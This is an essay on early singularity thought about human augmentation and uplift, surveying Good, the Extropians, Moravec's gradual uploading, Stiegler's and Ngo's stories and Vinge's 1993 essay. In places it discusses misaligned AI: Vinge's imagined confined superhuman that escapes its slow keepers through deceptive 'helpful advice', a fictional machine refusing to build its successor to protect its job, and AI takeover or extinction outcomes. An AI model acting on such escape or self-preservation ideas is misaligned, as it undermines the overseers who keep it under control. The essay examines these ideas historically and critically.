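# Early singularity scenarios of human uplift, from gradual augmentation by a benevolent superintelligence to humans kept as pets

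## What the early singularity writers were asking

A technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human's. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) added in *Technological Singularity* that older models of the future stop working at that point. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when anyone can build such machines, and whether they would be safe. A smaller literature, which begins around 1960 and grows on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, is about what would happen to the people alive at the time. Some of its writers expected those people to grow into superhuman minds in stages, and some expected a single leap. Others thought humans might stay as they were and live in the care of the new minds, much as pets live in the care of humans.

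### Good's argument

The reasoning behind most of this literature comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, had already guessed that a machine would pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it could do its own programming. The full argument came fourteen years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences:

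1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. (Later writers say "superintelligence" for a mind of roughly this kind.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

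The first such machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good answered two objections. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the cost, but thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognize it.

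Much depends on the condition that the machine be docile, and Good's writings contain more hopes for this than methods of achieving it. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, held that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two would make contact by satellite link and presumably decide to join together. To readers who doubted that a machine could have motives, he pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they had them. This example addresses whether a machine can pursue an aim, but not how to choose the aim or ensure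 that the machine keeps it.

Good makes only scattered remarks about what would become of people if the machine were docile, and they do not form a coherent account. In the 1962 essay, human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and the machines have to make political and economic suggestions to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they have caused. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. A few pages later, Good tries to estimate the machine's value in money. He takes an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world and multiplies it by a million, but adds that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might instead become redundant. In his conclusion he says only that society will change in an unimaginable way.

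Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Even if Vinge is wrong and the machine obeys people, it is still unclear what they would order it to do, and in particular whether they would ask to become more than human themselves.

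### The people who took the question up

The Extropians took up this question most eagerly. They came from transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. They took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine whose title was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. The British-born philosopher Max More, one of transhumanism's founders, co-founded the magazine in 1988 and wrote the essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" in 1990. In *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More*, Goertzel (2010) also credits him with organizing the first explicitly transhumanist conferences.

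According to *The Subculture*, their community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, the year More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute to publish a newsletter, hold conferences and run an email list. One of the founders recalled in a comment published by Roots of Progress that they were two graduate students with no money. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, most of them American. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, listed their enthusiasms, including space development, life extension, artificial intelligence, "smart drugs" and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. It also had separate entries on what the singularity is and when to expect it.

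This membership influenced what they wrote. People who already wanted longer lives and better brains, and who disliked being told what to do, tended to assume any sensible person would accept an offer of augmentation, and they gave less thought to people who would rather not.

The email list mattered more than the magazine for the scenarios that follow, because people there could criticize one another's imagined futures within hours. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 256,000 messages over twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, was a frequent contributor who wanted less talk and more planning. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians list as the closest thing to an original parent of a new list for "Singularitarians". He reported repeated complaints that the old list had too little on what to do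 now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The Singularity Institute, where he became a research fellow, followed in July 2000, according to a note to Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*.

A later list, SL4, was named after shock level four, the highest level on a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much future a person can contemplate calmly. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* gives a rule of thumb for finding one's own level: the levels below it seem boring and the levels above it seem flaky. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky warned newcomers that the list favored advanced topics over going through the basics again.

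### Augmentation, uplift, uploading and takeoff

These writers shared a vocabulary but did not always use it strictly. Augmentation means adding to the mental or physical capacities of an existing person. Mild forms are old. Good mentions a colleague's 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Good expected close partnerships between people and machines to produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine arrived.

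Uplift is the augmentation of a less capable being by a more capable one, so it involves a helper with its own powers and purposes. A person who has gone far beyond any human's capacities, through uplift or any other route, is a posthuman. The word "uplift" was familiar enough on the Extropians list by 1998 to appear in a joke. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence would not uplift humans.

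Uploading means transferring a person's mind to a computer, either all at once from a scan of the brain or gradually, by replacing its parts. It need not augment the mind. In the same exchange, Vinge pointed out that the most conservative sort of upload is the same mind running faster. Such people would look superhuman to the outside world, but they "would not become much greater within themselves".

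Takeoff is the rise of an AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft one takes years or decades. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates a soft takeoff with an invented scale on which rats score 10, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained two points a year would take 45 years to go from rat to average human and another 50 to reach Einstein.

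Good's four steps give a direction and no speed, and the Extropians fought over the speed at length. Yudkowsky had offered a piece of arithmetic. Suppose computers as capable as humans take over the research that makes computers faster, and need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling also takes them two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year goes by. The doubling after that takes six months. The calendar time adds up to

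2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years computing speed passes every finite limit.

The economist Robin Hanson did not believe the premise. He argued that if more thinking shortened the doubling time, the effect should already have appeared in the record, but the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times. Growth had also sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and had never thought it a plausible forecast. That was a fair reply, but it left him without an argument for the speed. Much later, in a paper on Good's thesis, Yudkowsky himself treated it as an open problem how large a return a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself.

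Vinge was also uncertain. When asked to bet, he told Finney and colleagues that a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he thought, was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage software of that complexity.

### Two different speeds

The dispute about takeoff concerns how fast machines change. How fast a particular person changes is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse because the word "gradual" is used for both. Here, gradual augmentation means changing one person in steps small enough for that person to understand and judge each before taking the next. Sudden transformation takes someone from human to far beyond human in one step, with no chance to stop and think partway. Either kind of personal change can occur with either kind of takeoff.

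| | The person changes gradually | The person changes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard takeoff** | An AI becomes superintelligent in a week, then helps people enlarge their minds over centuries. | An AI becomes superintelligent in a week and turns a volunteer into a posthuman the same afternoon. |
| **Soft takeoff** | AI improves over forty years while people add memory and faster interfaces a piece at a time. | AI improves over forty years, and then a person lies down under a scanner and wakes as a far larger mind. |

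Good had conflated the two in his 1959 lecture. He expected mechanical brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size, so he foresaw only a very short interval between having no good machine and having a great many superb ones. He favored research on ordinary computers because it would lengthen that interval and give people a chance to adapt. This advice assumes that people must adapt before the machines arrive. If the machines aimed to serve human beings, as Good also asked, people could do much of their adapting afterwards and take as long as they liked.

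After a hard takeoff, a superintelligence that remade itself in a week could still take centuries to augment a human being. Its speed sets only an upper limit on how fast the person changes, and someone who wants to follow each step has a good reason to refuse a faster pace. Vinge describes both speeds in a single essay. The runaway may come "in the blink of an eye", yet a person who means to live indefinitely has to keep growing, since a mind that stayed at one capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

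The calendar is a poor measure of the second speed in any case. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. At that ratio one week on the outside contains about nineteen thousand years of thought, enough for a great many small and well-considered steps. An uploaded person could then change gradually, by the definition above, in what everyone else would see as a few days. (If the upload came from a scan, the move into the computer would still have been a single step.)

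So the combination is coherent, but that doesn't make it likely. Its likelihood depends on whether the superintelligence wants to help and whether people can proceed without having to hurry. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, worried about the pressure to hurry even without a superintelligence in charge. He described a "social shear" in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together.

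Gradual augmentation may also do less than it seems to keep someone the same person, since small steps can still add up to a large change. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity is like a horizon, which people will never reach because they will see further as their own intelligence rises. Vinge granted that someone who becomes greater than human would see it that way. But he thought "horizon" assumed that the traveler remains the same person, which he saw as a problem when change is "large enough or fast enough". He compared this to an embryo becoming a child. That process is gradual, but it is still odd to describe the child as an enhanced embryo.

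Four questions bring out most of the differences between these futures: who changes, who controls the change, how fast it happens, and whether a person can refuse or reverse it. Scenarios that agree on one often differ on another. For example, a slow program of improvement that nobody may decline has little in common with a slow one that people can leave at any stage.

Good's fallback shows how much the other three questions can matter. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive advance in the sciences and arts would lie in "specially bred men and women". This is the slowest scenario of all, since it moves at the pace of human generations, and it would enhance only the descendants of people now living. Whoever selects the parents controls the process, and the people who are changed cannot refuse because the decision is made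 before they exist.

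## Change by small steps in Moravec and Stiegler, 1988–1989

Good's breeding scheme would have improved only people not yet born. Two works published about six months apart described how a living person might become more than human in small steps. One was a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other was a short story by Marc Stiegler, a software developer who also wrote science fiction. Moravec explains the mechanics at length but says little about why a person might hesitate, which is the main subject of Stiegler's story.

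### Moravec's operation

Moravec's book *Mind Children* came out in October 1988. In *After Life*, an article adapted from it, Moravec (1989) begins by saying that a longer life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He wants to know whether "you and I, personally" could take part.

He first ruled out two easier routes. Genetic engineering would help later generations, and would still leave them made of protein, with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second when computer parts switch billions of times. Moving a living brain into a robot body would cure most physical weaknesses but keep the biggest handicap, the brain's own fixed intelligence. So the mind had to come out of the brain, and he described an operation that would do it while the patient lay awake with only the skull numbed:

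1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the brain's surface. Microscopic machinery covers the hand, and a cable links it to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind.
2. The hand scans the top few millimeters. Magnetic resonance gives a three-dimensional chemical map, while arrays of antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons.
3. From these measurements, and from a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, the surgeon writes a program that models the top layer. The program gets copies of the inputs that the tissue is receiving.
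4. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the tissue's. A screen highlights any discrepancies, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect.
5. The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the nearby neurons and put the program's output in place of the tissue's. The patient presses, lets go and presses again, and should notice nothing.
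6. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect, and the hand cuts it away.
7. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimeter and begins on the next layer.

At the end of the operation, the skull is empty and the surgeon's hand rests deep in the brainstem, but the patient has not even lost their train of thought. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens the eyes of a new body, in a style and color chosen beforehand.

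Much of the operation's appeal comes from the order of the fifth and sixth steps, which lets the patient try each replacement while the original tissue is still there to go back to. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a later retelling, gives the surgeon billions of nanometer-scale fingers but has it remove the cells before connecting the simulation, so the original tissue is gone by the time the simulation is running.

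Even in the original order, the button offers less protection than it seems to. In a variant that Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, describes, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons and the patient tests each clump with a button. A brain has somewhere near a hundred billion neurons, which makes about a billion clumps. At one press a second the testing would take some thirty years. Any real patient would try a few clumps and take the surgeon's word for the others. Working by layers needs far fewer tests, but then each test covers an enormous number of neurons, and the patient has only a feeling of sameness to go on. (Philosophers have asked whether that feeling would prove anything, since a program with the right outputs would make the patient report it anyway.)

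The patient therefore depends heavily on the surgeon, which understands brains well enough to model living tissue on the spot and also controls the screen and the button. Moravec assumes the surgeon is honest. No one in the scene has the job of looking after the patient after the operation. Moravec's future includes superintelligent machines, but the patient is trying to keep up with them, and Moravec gives them no part in helping anyone do so.

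Moravec allowed readers to treat all this as a thought experiment, but said that he himself regarded it as a real and highly desirable possibility. His confidence rested partly on an estimate of computing power. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

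The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between these ratios and estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion instructions per second. Computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but at his rate of progress that would shift the dates by only about seven years. A larger problem is that the operation also needs a scanner that can follow individual neurons and a surgeon that understands what they are doing, and cheaper computers provide neither.

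### After the transfer

For readers who disliked the surgery, Moravec offered other ways to move a mind into a machine. One is a scan of the whole brain at once. Another is a small computer, worn perhaps like eyeglasses, that monitors its owner through the prime of life, learns to imitate every response, and takes over in a mechanical body when the owner dies. In a third, a surgeon cuts the bundle of nerve fibers between the brain's two halves and routes their signals through an outside computer. The computer at first only monitors the signals, then adds its own, and gradually takes over functions as the brain fails with age.

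He took his gentlest example from Vinge's novel *True Names*. An old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace her abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies. Because she does the work herself, she has at least as much control over each step as the patient with the button, but she has nobody to check her work when her judgment starts to fail.

None of these methods makes anyone more intelligent just by moving the mind. The surgery succeeds only if the patient can't tell that anything has happened. The enlargement comes later. Moravec's new computer has a control labeled "speed", which the surgeon had set to "slow" to keep the simulation in time with the old brain. The patient turns it up until thought runs a thousand times faster. Boredom then becomes a serious problem, so the first thing to edit is the point at which it sets in. Longer trains of thought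 require more short-term memory, and long-term memory has to grow too, because the patient now experiences most of a century during a month of outside events.

The precautions are therefore oddly timed. The patient compares signals and tests every layer during the operation, when nothing about the mind is supposed to change, but has no screen or button for the large changes that follow, the first of which is a thousandfold jump. A stored copy could give an unhappy patient a way back, though Moravec recommends copies as insurance against accidents.

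Moravec also expected people to lose their individual identities eventually. They would trade memories and skills, find that other people's were usually better than their own, and end up remembering mostly things that had happened to somebody else. This is a strange result for a procedure he had introduced as a way to gain the machines' advantages "without loss of personal identity". His theory of pattern identity holds that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the matter carrying them is "mere jelly". The theory implies that the patient survives the operation, but not obviously that anyone survives the trading of memories, because trading changes the pattern itself. Moravec accepts that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy".

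### Machines as descendants

Uploading is a minor part of Moravec's larger story, which is about evolution. Genes built nervous systems that could learn. Learning led to culture, and culture led to machines that are repeating in years what took biology millions of years. Moravec calls these machines "our artificial progeny" and expects them to design smarter progeny of their own. In the New Yorker review *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) took Moravec to be proposing a new branch on the tree of life that would require a fundamentally different classification of living things.

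If the machines are humanity's children, it matters less to Moravec whether any particular human joins them. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, says that humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". The two outcomes may be equally good for humanity as a lineage, but they differ greatly for someone alive at the time, who would leave the future to the machines in the first case and share in it in the second.

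In the 1994 essay, Moravec describes what would happen to people who stay human. Robots do the work, and the state taxes the robot companies to fund pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age toward birth. Human voters keep the companies obedient through taxes and laws built into the machines' motives. Moravec has few qualms about holding minds superior to ours in "disenfranchised bondage", since their makers can build them to enjoy it, but this is hard to reconcile with calling them our children.

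In Moravec's scenario, people on Earth may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human being, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec wants this rule for safety, because a person who has become an extensible robot could trample the planet by accident.

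So the law turns what could have been a gradual change into a single large decision, which people must make while they are still within human bounds. Waiting is also risky. In space, beings that fall behind their neighbors are likely to be eaten for their materials and useful thoughts, and Moravec says this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before leaving. As a hedge, he suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy that has been edited, without being asked, to prefer staying.

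### Stiegler's reluctant heroine

Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" appeared in the April 1989 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*. In the opening lines, quoted in an online summary by JumpCrisscross, a woman of 25 works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier. Jack, who is almost 33, works with computers. She is surprised that he takes an interest in her, because he is so smart and she is "so ... normal". Stiegler chose a character who had never thought of wanting to move her mind out of her skull, whereas Moravec had written for readers who already wanted to.

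Jack tells her about the singularity, which he defines as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. He says that everyday problems will fade away and that she will be immortal, but she does not want to be. The story puts the singularity at least a hundred years off, when she would be 125 or older, so some of the new technology has to reach her well before then if she is to live to see it. Around the start of 2026, readers discussed Jack's description in a Hacker News thread that the mirror site frontpage reproduces.

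This definition is about how well people keep up, and one reader in the thread noticed that it does not mention superintelligent machines. That focus suits a story about small steps. If the singularity is the point at which people can no longer adjust, someone who keeps adjusting a little at a time might live through the whole period without ever feeling that she had reached it.

Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, a short notice of the story, describes headbands, nanobots (microscopic robots), rejuvenation and immortality coming into the protagonist's life one after another. Each brings questions and worries until she tries it herself, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". Another reader described the augmentations as small, with benefits plain even to someone with no interest in transhumanism. She ends up very far from the mountain. Readers mention her talking with aliens,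 and smiling at the thought of cobwebs as she goes through crude records from before the singularity. Jack, who told her it was coming, does not live to see it. One reader connected his death to an early hint about heart trouble in his family.

Trying something is usually a good way to find out whether a worry was justified, but a device that acts on the mind can also end the worry by changing the person who tries it. She would find it hard to tell which had happened, and the words "it just didn't seem to matter" fit both cases.

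Several people in the frontpage thread thought Stiegler was gradually winning his readers over to technology, just as his heroine is won over. One called the story "technology propaganda", in which a skeptic learns to accept the wonders of tech. Another compared it to the tale of the frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly, and waited in vain for a conflict. A third sensed persuasion techniques and began to skim. An admirer who had kept the story bookmarked for years replied that it had changed what he agreed with, and asked why anyone would close their mind to a persuasive argument.

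The frog comparison assumes that the heroine's gradual change harms her, which is what it needs to prove. The frog is boiled, but by most accounts the heroine flourishes, though one reader found her existence sad and miserable. A better criticism came from someone who wanted to see the same method used for the opposite story, in which people slide into serfdom and escapism by equally pleasant stages. Each step in that story could be as small and welcome as hers, so people taking such steps can judge very little about where they lead from how gentle they are.

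Whether the woman consented depends partly on who seduced her. The publisher's description of Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) calls technology the "gentle seducer" that eases people from Earth to mastery of the universe. Technology has no intentions, so on that reading nobody tricked her. One reader who knew the story well thought that the seducer was Jack and that the augmentations turn out to be his gifts. In that case he might have misled her, but he had told her at the start that she would be immortal. She turned immortality down, then reached it anyway by accepting a series of offers. People who judge consent one decision at a time will see nothing wrong, but those who think her first refusal should have counted for something will want to know when she took it back, and there may have been no such moment.

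Another reader, who was fond of the story, eventually noticed that Stiegler had made the problem easier by writing about a relatively isolated person. With few people around her, she can take as long as she likes over each step without losing anything. Finney's "social shear", in which some people race ahead while others hang back, can only happen in a larger group. The same is true of the risk in Moravec's outer space, where a person's neighbors set the pace and slowness can be fatal.

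### Ngo's version with an AI assistant

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, borrowed Stiegler's pattern for "The Gentle Romance", a story published in January 2025, and credited "The Gentle Seduction" as an inspiration. Ngo's hero is a lonely programmer who buys augmented reality glasses and leaves their AI assistant switched off.

| What he takes up | What holds him back | What moves him |
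|---|---|---|
| The assistant in his glasses | He hates the thought of something watching and judging him | Every app has its own AI, and none of them can see what the others know |
| Messages in images instead of text | They might carry subliminal messages | A friend who has learned them answers faster and better than he can |
| A "meta-self" that predicts what he would think after longer reflection | He resents being told what to do | Its predictions save him days of work |
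| A scanner that reads his thoughts | Nothing; he buys one straight away | The meta-self sometimes sounds alien |
| A surgical implant that can write memories into his brain | He weighs it for weeks | He dislikes shutting down copies of parts of his mind and losing what they remember |
| Life without a body | The story mentions nothing | His brain has become the slowest part of him |

Most of these purchases fix a fault in an earlier one. He needs the scanner because the meta-self is not a close enough likeness, and the implant because the scanner led to the copies. This is a more convincing motive than simple temptation, and it lets him reach the final result without ever wanting it or even thinking about it. He does gain a great deal on the way. He learns to be kinder to himself, makes friends, and marries a woman named Elena.

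He considers the implant for weeks, and its safeguards make him check every edit two or three times. The last step in the table is the only one he clearly cannot undo, and Ngo describes it in a few sentences. He and Elena lie down together in a hospital, their bodies "drift into a final sleep", and he barely feels the transition. Afterwards the two merge into one mind, raise three children who have never had bodies, and join a hivemind, a group whose members think as one. This resembles the merging of memories that Moravec had forecast, but Ngo is more careful to let members separate again. When the hivemind cannot agree on whether to settle other stars, it splits temporarily so that each original member can decide alone.

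Many readers loved the story, and others were horrified. Some saw the hospital scene as a double suicide, after which copies carried on. One compared the hero to a ship that workmen take apart plank by plank and rebuild as a house. Whether they are right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Other readers were alarmed much earlier, when he starts passing off the assistant's jokes as his own. They saw a puppet losing the ability to think for himself, and their objection would stand even if he survived the hospital.

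A defender answered that the characters can reflect before each step, and that nobody threatens their jobs if they refuse. That describes the implant fairly but not the hospital, where the story shows no reflection. The same reader said that the likelier futures were much worse, with everyone dead and nothing even resembling a human copy left behind. That may be true, but it is a reason to prefer the story's future to extinction, and the people who found the story horrifying had not argued for extinction.

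Readers also had practical doubts. One asked how the hero keeps a job talking to customers when the AIs understand people so well, and where the AIs have gone by the end. Another thought machines left to themselves would build their own civilization and leave merged humans behind. Ngo gives his hero the patient helper missing from Moravec's account, but he does not explain why the helper is trustworthy or who controls it.

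One reader compared the couple to trees strangling one another underground. Ngo replied that two minds can gain almost without limit from growing together if they are careful and skillful enough. He said very few people are, and that he had wanted to show what it would look like for AI to provide most of the skill. In the story, though, the skill the AI provides includes judgment. Near the beginning, the assistant promises the hero that he will one day look back on his present self with love, and when he asks how it can know, it tells him to wait and see. The promise comes true in the last paragraph, but by then the assistant and its successors have spent decades helping to shape the person who confirms it.

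## Vinge in 1993 on becoming superhuman or living beside it

Moravec and Stiegler each followed one person through the change. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked what the future would hold for everyone, including people who stayed as they were. He wrote the essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He admitted that for the months after the singularity he could offer only an analogy to the rise of humankind among the animals.

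### Four routes and a window of 25 years

Vinge thought science could produce greater-than-human intelligence in any of four ways:

- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with the people who use it, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
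- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route leaves people out. In the others, people either become more intelligent themselves or are part of the system that becomes superintelligent, so the route taken would partly determine what happened to them.

Vinge expected one of the routes to succeed within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge wrote more specifically that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In notes added in 2003, he still thought the range reasonable. He died in March 2024, according to organism.earth's *Vernor Vinge*.

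The forecast rested mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported the range of opinion at a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. Vinge conceded that if this minority was right, there might never be a singularity.

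By 2003 he thought the best argument against a singularity was the difficulty of managing complex software, the reason behind the second of his 1998 bets. He put it as a half-joking law, in which *E* is the greatest effectiveness a software system can reach, *H* is the effectiveness of the hardware under it, and *k* is a constant:

*E* = *k* log *H*

Under this law, each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to what the software can do, so exponential growth in hardware yields only slow, steady gains in ability. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge called the law "a bungle" as stated, because he had no measure of software's effectiveness.

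However, Vinge was sure that a singularity would come if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He therefore did not think people could prevent a singularity by agreeing not to build anything more intelligent than humans.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

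K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, accepted that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could confine them and safely examine and use their results. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

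The prisoner in this example has an ordinary human mind that runs fast. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, though he said he could not describe it precisely. To show that the difference is large, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

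By this standard, Moravec's patient, who turns the speed control up a thousandfold, has become only weakly superhuman. In the original essay, Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A human would also need rewiring to become more than weakly superhuman, and that is much harder than making a mind run faster.

The dog comparison may make the gap look wider than it is. Unlike a dog, a person with a thousand extra years could read, take notes and study their own brain, and might work out how to rewire it. For humans, weak superhumanity could therefore be a stage on the way to the strong kind. Robin Hanson made the related argument that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had no decisive answer. He still felt intuitively that superhumans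 would be unknowable, but he had also come to find a more moderate picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human's but would have extraordinarily good "intuition" because so much more went on below awareness. That sort of augmentation would be easier to contemplate, since the part of a person that makes decisions could stay roughly as it is.

### What might become of people

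Vinge's futures run from terrible to splendid. The first is physical extinction, on which he spent little more than a sentence.

He suspected that another outcome might be scarier, in which the nearest thing to a human being left in the world might be a component of a machine. A superhuman mind would probably be a society of simpler minds, some of which might need to be about as intelligent as a person. Many kinds of machines would need similar components. Some would only process signals and would resemble whales more than humans. Others might be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that a psychiatrist of 1993 would have put them in a hospital. Vinge did not say that anyone would turn living people into such components. He also did not say whether the components would suffer, which matters a great deal. A builder could make them enjoy the work, but Moravec used the same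 idea to excuse keeping robots in bondage.

Vinge drew a kinder future from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots have laws built into their minds. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to grant the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". Vinge added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

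The aside shows that people who could have anything they liked would still be the gods' wards, and that Vinge, at least, would notice. It is also unclear whether the gods could grant his wish to become one of them. They grant only safe wishes ("whatever that means", Vinge wrote), and this might be the least safe of all, since the new god would start out with human motives and no built-in laws. The gods could add the laws as part of the change, but then he would give up some control over his own mind. Vinge did not discuss this problem because he doubted that such gods would ever exist. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the more dangerous models. He cut the gods and the wish from a shorter version of the essay.

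Vinge most wanted humans to become their own successors. He hoped that the new beings' knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. It could be a golden age in which progress continued and people lived as long as the universe could be made to last. He also hoped that the successors would be kind to people who chose to stay unaltered. They might even let these "stay-behinds" believe that they were masters of godlike slaves, though this would be only an "appearance".

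The word "appearance" is uncomfortable because it means the stay-behinds would be in the same position as the gods' wards while believing they were in charge. That might spare their pride, but people who are wrong about who runs their world cannot make an informed decision to stay as they are.

Humans left behind would also have little to bargain with, so good treatment would depend on the superhumans' goodwill. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had suggested that the new beings would go on depending on those left behind. Vinge disagreed, because the new beings would soon have their own infrastructure. He found it more plausible that the two kinds could share a world, as humans and bacteria do. The superintelligences might even prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might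 still be stuck where the humans were.

### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge turned back to I. J. Good for a principle that might produce such goodwill, crediting him with a "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution is uncertain, because Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it. He asked his readers for help, but they pointed him only to related work on "metalaw", a proposed code for dealings with extraterrestrials, and he still had no reference ten years later.

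Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe it. He said the trouble was that its payoff in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is "so hard to articulate". He did not explain why, but comparing the rule with ordinary cooperation makes the reason fairly clear. Two people of similar power who deal with each other repeatedly have a selfish reason to behave well, because each can return a kindness or punish a betrayal. Humans can do neither to a superintelligence. If the superintelligence has superiors of its own, it wants kindness from them, but they take no part in its dealings with humans and may never learn of those dealings, so being kind to humans does not obviously benefit it.

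Vinge still thought the rule might provide evidence about how plausible such kindness is in this universe, if people managed to follow it toward creatures weaker than themselves. The inference is reasonable but weak. It would show that one sort of powerful mind can be kind without getting anything in return, but humans are social animals who raise helpless young, and a mind with a different origin might not have the same habit. People might also fail the test, since Vinge himself used the ways people relate to animals to explain why the future might be frightening.

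### Intelligence amplification

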